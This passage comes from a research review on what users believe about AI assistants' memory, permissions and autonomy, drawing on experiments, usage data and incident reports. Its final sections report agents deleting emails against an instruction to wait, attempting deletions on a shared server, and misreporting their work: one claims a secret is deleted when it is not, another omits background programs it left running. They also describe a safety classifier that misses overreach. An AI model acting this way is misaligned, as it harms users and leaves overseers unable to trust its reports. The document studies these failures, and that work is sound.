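Some participants probably wanted the travel insurance or the lounge pass. A user who wants something outside the task and approves it after reading what it costs has not made a mistake. Participants are less likely to have wanted the agent to read private messages, which the standing-rules group allowed in 17 of 23 cases, but they may not have minded because the messages weren't real.

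The standing-rules group approved more of the actions. A preference for the actions themselves can't easily explain this, since most participants were randomly assigned to their groups. People in that group may have felt more comfortable saying yes because they had asked to be consulted, much as the alerts in HAT-Lab reassured people who had missed an attack. Yan's ratings don't support this guess, because people felt about equally in control in all three groups.

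At the end, Yan showed participants a list of the actions the agent had carried out and asked them to mark each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Of the data Yan collected, these answers would help most, but the paper does not report them. Someone who approved the lounge pass and was still fine with it probably wanted it, while someone who approved it and then marked it as unwanted had made some kind of mistake. To tell whether the mistake came from a false belief or a lapse of attention, a researcher would also have to ask people what they had thought they were approving.

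## Experiments that try to change what users believe

In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, people shared data more often if they wrongly thought the task needed it, but the researchers couldn't show that the belief was the cause. A better test is to change the beliefs of randomly chosen participants and see whether they then act differently from the rest. Such an experiment supports teaching users only if the lesson makes their beliefs more accurate and they then do better with the system, which is much harder to show than the change in beliefs.

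### A 15-minute lesson

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender worked. Their 62 participants, only one of whom knew any computer science, used AuPair, an internet radio service the researchers had built. Users started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs or telling it to prefer or avoid descriptions such as "garage rock".

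Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen group of 30 then spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair determined that two artists were similar, which features of a recording it could detect, and where its descriptive words came from. This knowledge was practical because someone who understands how AuPair weighs words can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

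Participants took a six-question quiz after the tutorial and again on the fifth day, after using AuPair at home. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Each answer scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4 based on how many options the participant could rule out, so total scores could range from −24 to 24.

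The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher both times, with or without the weighting for confidence. Neither group's score changed significantly between the two quizzes, so the lesson's effect lasted, but using AuPair taught people little. Using it did seem to make the untrained group more confident. Their average confidence in their account of how AuPair worked rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost level with the trained group's 5.3. The Rutgers surveys suggested the same pattern, but they compared different people, whereas Kulesza and colleagues questioned the same people twice.

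Whether the lesson helped people get better music is less clear. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists, and people with higher quiz scores were not significantly more satisfied. The evidence for a practical benefit comes from how much each person's score changed between the two quizzes. People who improved more were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, although improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. They also spent less time using it. In the trained group, people who improved more also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39), but there was almost no correlation in the untrained group (0.01).

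Nobody assigned people to improve during those five days, so making adjustments may have caused the improvement. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this because untrained people who made many adjustments learned no more than the others. But a lesson might enable people to learn from their adjustments. The count of adjustments also included requests for the next song, which could be a sign of a bad station. The abstract reports that people who improved most were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction, but the direct test of satisfaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

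The lesson did no obvious harm. Trained participants did not find AuPair more mentally demanding, and 22 of the 30 became more confident with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 untrained participants. That difference could be due to chance, since comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06.

### Showing people how the system works

Explanations can also appear in a product while people use it. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 people and four versions of a chatbot that searched the web. The plainest version showed only the answer. The second added links to its sources, and the third also showed the search query that the system had written from the user's request and the earlier conversation. The fourth added a yes-or-no label showing whether the answer appeared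 in the sources. Participants thought aloud as they did tasks such as identifying a mushroom.

The participants were experienced users who rated their own technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10. Even so, most knew only in general terms that a model trained on a lot of text produced the answers, and couldn't explain how their question had led to a particular answer. One participant first said that the system calculates the probability of the next word, and later said that it finds resources in a database and assembles a response.

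The extra information did little to fill these gaps. Participants liked the links, but only three, who already knew more than most, took them as a sign that the chatbot had searched the web. Some of the others had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer, so they had good reason not to draw that conclusion. The researchers showed the search query so that participants would see that the chatbot used the earlier conversation. Participants missed this but found the query useful for continuing the search themselves in an ordinary search engine.

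Some participants became more careful. One noticed that a link in the mushroom task had nothing to do with mushrooms, and decided to look at all the websites. Only one participant said they had become less careful by the end. Average satisfaction fell from 5.0 out of 7 with the plain version to 3.4 with the third and 4.3 with the last. If people were less satisfied because they were noticing real errors, the extra information was working. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, so they may have grown tired or remembered earlier bad answers.

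Degachi and colleagues suggest letting users turn off the conversation history for a particular question. They expect this to give people more control and make them more aware of how the system handles their requests. A similar switch, labelled "use saved preferences", could have shown Nadia why starting a new chat didn't stop her assistant from offering morning meetings.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) disclosed far more. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, a companion chatbot. Day's software kept a psychological profile of each person, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to them and goals for the next conversation. The researchers instructed Day either to pursue topics in depth or to change the subject often, and switched between the two instructions on set dates. Participants had agreed to talk to an AI that mimicked human behaviour,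 but knew nothing about the profiles, the goals or the switch.

The researchers revealed these things in stages during an interview after the last chat. Participants first reread their own conversations, then read extracts from other people's, and finally saw the profile, memories, advice and goals that Day had used with them.

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently afterwards. One had thought that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but found that this version never went deeper with anyone. Even so, 16 still credited Day with adapting to them. They may have been right, because the software updated its profile of each person from their chats. A researcher scoring the belief "it adapts to me" would have to ask which behaviour the participant meant.

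After the disclosure, 12 participants wanted to set their own limits, such as telling Day not to change the subject until they were ready. Others had little use for the information. One said that you don't need to think about how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum, and another preferred not to know, because he would keep looking for "hooks" in the conversation. Because the disclosure came after the chats, the study can't show whether informed users would have confided less in Day or used the limits they asked for.

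Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design," in which a chatbot reveals its goals and memory on request. This would suit the man who didn't want to look for hooks. It would do much less for someone who doesn't know the chatbot keeps a profile, because that person won't ask to see it.

### Descriptions that change beliefs without correcting them

People also learn about AI from advertisements, news reports and the way products are presented. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three short videos or no video. All three videos included the same primer on how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions.

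Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had generalized beyond what it told them. The video raised ratings for both cognitive capacities, such as reasoning (5.00 vs. 4.47), and emotional ones (2.15 vs. 1.62).

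Researchers can't mark most of these ratings right or wrong, just as they can't mark answers to Verasight's question about intentions. A clearer problem is that people who watched a video were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7), even though the companion video led to different ratings from the other two. The greater confidence can't have been equally justified in every group.

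Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was banned. The companion video again raised participants' ratings of language models' mental capacities, but none of the videos significantly changed how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was about 75% of the time.

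The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Viewers agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its contradictory ones, a larger drop than in the other groups. Across all participants, the figures were 85% and 62%. The added sensitivity is a good sign, but half of the contradictory answers were correct, so rejecting more of them would not by itself have led to more correct answers. It would help users who responded to a contradiction by checking another source. The video both used the word "machine" and explained how models generate text, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

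How an assistant is presented can also affect beliefs about its autonomy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about a fictional assistant called Corion. Some descriptions said Corion was autonomous, which in this study meant that it governed itself, for example by turning itself on and changing its own goals. Others said it was sentient, meaning that it could sense and feel.

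In one experiment, the text said only whether Corion could sense and feel. Participants who read that it could rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it couldn't. In two later experiments, the text also said whether Corion acted independently, and the statement about sensing and feeling then affected autonomy ratings much less. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.73 and 0.62 for the statement about independence, and 0.05 and 0.04 for the statement about sensing and feeling.

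If real products have the same effect, an assistant that talks about its feelings could lead people to overestimate what it does on its own, and a plain statement of when it asks for approval could correct most of that error. But participants only read a description of an imaginary product. People who use an assistant every day have other evidence, and may ignore a statement that seems to conflict with that evidence.

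In all three experiments that varied Corion's autonomy, participants thought AI was more harmful after reading about an autonomous Corion, but they were no more likely to support bans on advanced AI. Describing Corion as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment, decreased it in another and did not change it in a third. Pauketat and colleagues show that a description can make people more wary of AI in general, but they measured attitudes, not whether wary people would check an agent's work more carefully.

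### Changing the system instead

*Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2025) studied the opposite approach, in which the system adjusts to what its users expect. The researchers randomly assigned 63 people to one of three chatbots that answered questions about claiming travel expenses. The first gave a single answer to each question, like an FAQ page. The second always led the user through a series of questions. The third, the adaptive chatbot, either answered directly or offered guidance, depending on the user's first message. Participants rated their expectations on five-point scales before and after three conversations.

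| | Single answer | Step by step | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reached the right answer | 57% | 46% | 81% |
| Average number of turns | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| Significant changes in what users believed | It can't help with vague questions, hold a longer conversation or give more than general answers | It doesn't understand ordinary language well | None |

Users of the two rigid chatbots learned some of the chatbots' limits, largely by running into them. Users of the adaptive chatbot showed no significant change in their beliefs but succeeded most often. More accurate beliefs therefore didn't accompany better results, which weakens the case for treating accuracy as the goal.

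However, the adaptive chatbot may have succeeded partly because it interpreted users' messages better, not only because it adapted to them. It used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to interpret what people typed, while the other two chatbots used a simpler program that matched similar sentences. Vanderlyn and colleagues attribute the differences in results to the amount of guidance, because all three chatbots drew on the same prepared texts. But the difference in language processing would also explain why users of the step-by-step chatbot lost confidence in its ability to understand ordinary language.

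Adapting to a user is also riskier when an assistant can act. The expenses chatbot asks a few unnecessary questions if it misjudges what someone wants, but if Nadia's assistant wrongly guesses that she expects it to move meetings without asking, her guests get an email. A safer way to fit the system to her beliefs would be to start with the narrowest access and autonomy that users commonly expect. For example, Nadia believes her assistant sees only the messages she shows it, and a product could make that true by default.

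### Better understanding or safer defaults

The main objection to teaching users is that better defaults would protect more of them, including people who never open the settings or don't know there is anything to learn. A lesson also has to be about a particular product, and it can go out of date as quickly as Cursor's account of its ignore list did. The group that learned about AuPair needed 15 minutes with a tutor for one music service that stayed the same for five days. Few people would spend that long on every assistant they use, and again after each update.

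Even a perfect lesson might leave much of the problem unsolved. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues shared more than a third of the data they had correctly judged unnecessary. A default that withheld such data would not require users to act on what they know. Warnings have a similar weakness to lessons, and those in HAT-Lab even seemed to reassure some of the people who then missed an attack.

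Users still have to choose what to delegate, whatever the defaults are. A company can require an assistant to ask before it opens an archive, but the company can't know whether Nadia's archive contains passwords or whether finding an old invoice is worth the risk. The table lists some defaults that would help her and the decisions she would still have to make.

| Problem | Safer default | What Nadia still has to decide |
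|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read passwords in her archive. | It can't open archived mail until she allows it. | Whether a task justifies opening the archive, and for how long |
| Moving a meeting emails the guests. | It asks before any change that notifies other people. | Whether she meant to move the meeting or was only considering it |
| An old preference affects new chats. | It shows which saved notes it used. | Which notes to keep |
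| It sometimes gets time zones wrong. | It shows the time in each guest's city before saving. | Which meetings are important enough to check |

Many safer defaults also work by asking the user, so they still depend on the user's understanding. In Yan's experiment, participants approved almost half of the overreach actions that automatic review referred to them. A strict default can also prompt people to loosen it. When the assistant can't find an invoice, Nadia will probably give it access to her archive, and this is when she most needs to know what else she is letting it read.

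Companies also have their own reasons for choosing defaults. The chatbot that Christakis describes personalises advertising by default, and users have to know that the setting exists before they can change it. Relying on defaults alone would be unwise when the company that sets them benefits from wider access to its users' data.

The case for starting with defaults is stronger than the case for starting with teaching when a mistake is hard to undo and most users would want the same protection. Few people would want an assistant to expose their passwords or delete their only copy of a file, and they shouldn't need a lesson to prevent it. Teaching is more useful for choices that depend on the person, and it could be much shorter than the AuPair tutorial. When Nadia opens her archive, a sentence saying that the assistant will be able to read every message in it would correct her false belief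 when it matters.

None of the experiments described here compares teaching users with making the assistant's defaults stricter. A test could randomly assign people to an assistant with its current defaults or with stricter ones, and give half of each group a short lesson on what it can open, remember and do without asking. Several weeks later, the researchers would score everyone's beliefs against an answer key and count the unnecessary actions each person had allowed and the useful ones they had refused. If the lesson reduced mistakes only under the current defaults, stricter defaults would make it unnecessary, but if it also reduced mistakes under the stricter defaults, people would need both.

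## Records and incidents from assistants in everyday use

Companies that run AI assistants log what each assistant saved and did, and which actions its user approved. These logs cover months of real work, which a one-hour experiment can't, but they don't record what users believed their assistants could do. For example, a log could show that Nadia's assistant opened an archived message, but it wouldn't show that she had thought the assistant couldn't open one.

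### What ChatGPT saved about its users

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory using records that 80 users had requested and donated. Each user had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. ChatGPT saves memories with an internal tool, and the records show each time the tool ran. The researchers found 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants, and traced each memory to the message that triggered it.

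A keyword search found that only 84 of these memories (4%) followed a message that asked for one, with words such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. The search could have missed requests like "from now on, answer in French", but it is unlikely to have missed enough of them to change the result substantially. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but a user who thinks it remembers only what they tell it to remember would be wrong about nearly all of these memories.

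The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the memories by content. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing data that the GDPR specially protects, such as health information. Among participants, 35% had a memory about their health. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT is trained not to save such sensitive information unless the user asks. But 7% of 2,050 is about 144 memories, so even if all 84 requested memories were of this kind, ChatGPT must have saved some 60 without a request. The 7% is a rough figure, because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time in a sample of 100. If it is roughly right, a user who had read the documentation would have had good reason to believe, wrongly, that ChatGPT would not save such information unasked, much like the user who complained about Cursor's ignore list.

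Fifty-two percent of the memories included something about the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal. One memory was that the user had felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

It is harder to say how faithful the memories were. The paper's abstract describes 84% of them as directly grounded in what users had written, but this figure is based on the share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A memory could consist entirely of the user's own words and still get their meaning wrong. GPT-4o's ratings of whether each memory followed from the conversations are more informative. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some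 of the unsupported memories probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to, so they may have been accurate.

### An answer key for each user

Dash and colleagues studied participants' records and not their beliefs, but the same records could provide an answer key for each person. Suppose a researcher takes ten saved memories from Nadia's records and writes ten more in the same style, based on things she told the assistant that it never saved. All 20 statements are true of her, so she can't reject any as wrong about her life. She says which ones she thinks the assistant saved, and her hit rate and false alarm rate give a *d′* and a *c* for her beliefs about the assistant's memory. There would be plenty of material for the unsaved items, because fewer than one in ten messages in the study's 1,058 conversations led to a memory.

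The researcher would have to question Nadia before she requested her records, because she might read them. The answer key would cover only what the assistant saved, and it wouldn't show whether a saved memory ever affected a later answer or whether Nadia had since deleted it.

Researchers have already combined donated chats with questionnaires. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated their conversations and then answered questions about how often they used chatbots and for what. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues studied how often people hand personal judgments and decisions over to a chatbot. They asked their questions before collecting the chats, which made it possible to score the answers. Their 52 US participants ranked the ways they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then uploaded their chat histories, 140,834 messages in all. A language model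 sorted the messages into eight roles, such as making a decision for the user or laying out options. Participants shared only these labels with the researchers, not the chats. A study of memory could protect privacy in a similar way.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" fourth, but it came first in their records. One was surprised that they had asked the AI for an opinion or a decision 66% of the time. The correct answers were uncertain, since people can disagree about whether "What should my fitness goals be?" asks for a decision. Participants were also reporting beliefs about their own habits, not about what the assistant could do. But if people misremember what they asked for, researchers shouldn't rely on their memory of what an assistant did in response.

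### What a 93% approval rate means

The most widely quoted figure about user oversight is that people approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which does not state the time period, the number of users or the counting method. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate could be a sign of carelessness, but we would also expect one if nearly all the requests were sound. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 70 of which they should refuse. If one reads every request and refuses those 70, and the other refuses 7% at random, both have an approval rate of 93%.

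| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Sound requests approved | 930 of 930 | 865 of 930 |
| Unsound requests approved | 0 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

A researcher can't use the approval rate alone to tell these users apart, because it doesn't show which requests were unsound. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So they don't approve everything, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a request to run a test, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a better one.

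The August announcement also describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is better evidence of fatigue than Yan's 11-minute study could provide, although the announcement doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

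Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, their *d′* would be about 0.8, which means they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but not well. They might have been more careful on their own computers, since they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. The experiment also can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and correctly believed it could do no harm in a test environment. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, so an independent replication would be valuable.

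#### Rules that allow more than they seem to

Nobody seems to have asked users what they believe their permission settings allow. As of June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing every command. The settings file doesn't show whether a user understood this and accepted the risk or thought the rule covered only the project's own scripts. Researchers could find out with a prediction item such as "With this rule in place, could the agent delete a folder without asking you?"

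The correct answers to some simpler questions have changed. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had already set a different default. In this mode, an AI classifier checks risky actions in place of the user. The statement "Claude Code asks me before it runs a command" was therefore true by default in July but false for many people by September. Anthropic notifies users in the product, but its records of who received the notice wouldn't show who understood it.

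The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, so a user who believes that it catches everything dangerous would be wrong. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

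### How experienced users supervise

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

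Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Similarly, 69.2% of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. But users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so the rise in interruptions may partly replace refusals. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user has spotted a mistake. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

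The most experienced users in these figures are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had 750 sessions when Anthropic published the figures in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from the start, and people who disliked working this way may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

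Neither study measured what users believed about the agent, so neither shows that people do better if they understand it. The rating was of expertise in the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. The rating also took into account whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

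### Incidents that exposed a false belief

Accounts of incidents sometimes include what the user expected, which usage records leave out. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) quotes her instruction to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

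Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the task filled the model's context, and that the software lost Yue's instruction when it compressed the contents to make room. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent ignored her commands. The two accounts point to different false beliefs. Yue was wrong to think that the agent would obey her instruction if it ignored it, or that it would still have the instruction when it mattered if the software dropped it.

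Yue's own words show that she had told the agent to wait. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust. It is fairly safe to infer that she expected the instruction to hold for the whole task. It is less certain that she expected she could stop the agent from her phone, because people in an emergency will try whatever is at hand.

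She had first tested the agent on a small inbox, as a careful user should. But that inbox probably never filled the context, so the test could not have revealed the problem. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete email, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

People can also credit agents with too much autonomy. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 in which 20 AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave in a laboratory. Before one of the planned tests, an owner saw two agents replying to each other repeatedly, panicked and took one of them down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The owner's belief is fairly well documented, because the paper describes the reaction and calls it an overreaction. The agents had far more access than OpenClaw's makers recommend, so the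 laboratory was not typical of everyday use, but the owner's mistake was accidental and not part of a staged attack.

In other cases, researchers can only guess what the user believed. Anthropic describes an example from its internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic suggests that the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but there is no record of what the user had in mind.

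The same gap appears when people make their chats public. The WildChat research project offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed twice to let it collect and publish their conversations. The dataset now holds 3.2 million conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) questions how many users read the agreement or fully understood it. Users may have agreed twice without expecting strangers to read their chats. The doubt is reasonable, but researchers can't ask the users because they are anonymous. A project starting now could ask each user, just after they consent, who will be able to read the conversation.

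### When the agent's own report misleads

Many users learn what an agent did from its own summary, which can be wrong. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

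A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In one planned test that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked Ash to update a file and keep checking whether it had gone out of date. Ash started two background programs and announced that the setup was complete, but neither program had a stopping condition. Someone who read only the announcement could have assumed the job would end by itself.

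An omission is harder to catch than a false claim. Ash's owner could check the claim about the secret by opening the mailbox, but a user who doesn't know that a program is still running has no reason to look for it. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. That habit would catch an unsupported claim but could miss a side effect the agent never mentions. In the survey, 67.0% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or record of steps. A log written by the surrounding software will include the command that started the program even when the agent's summary omits it, but the user has to know that the two can differ.
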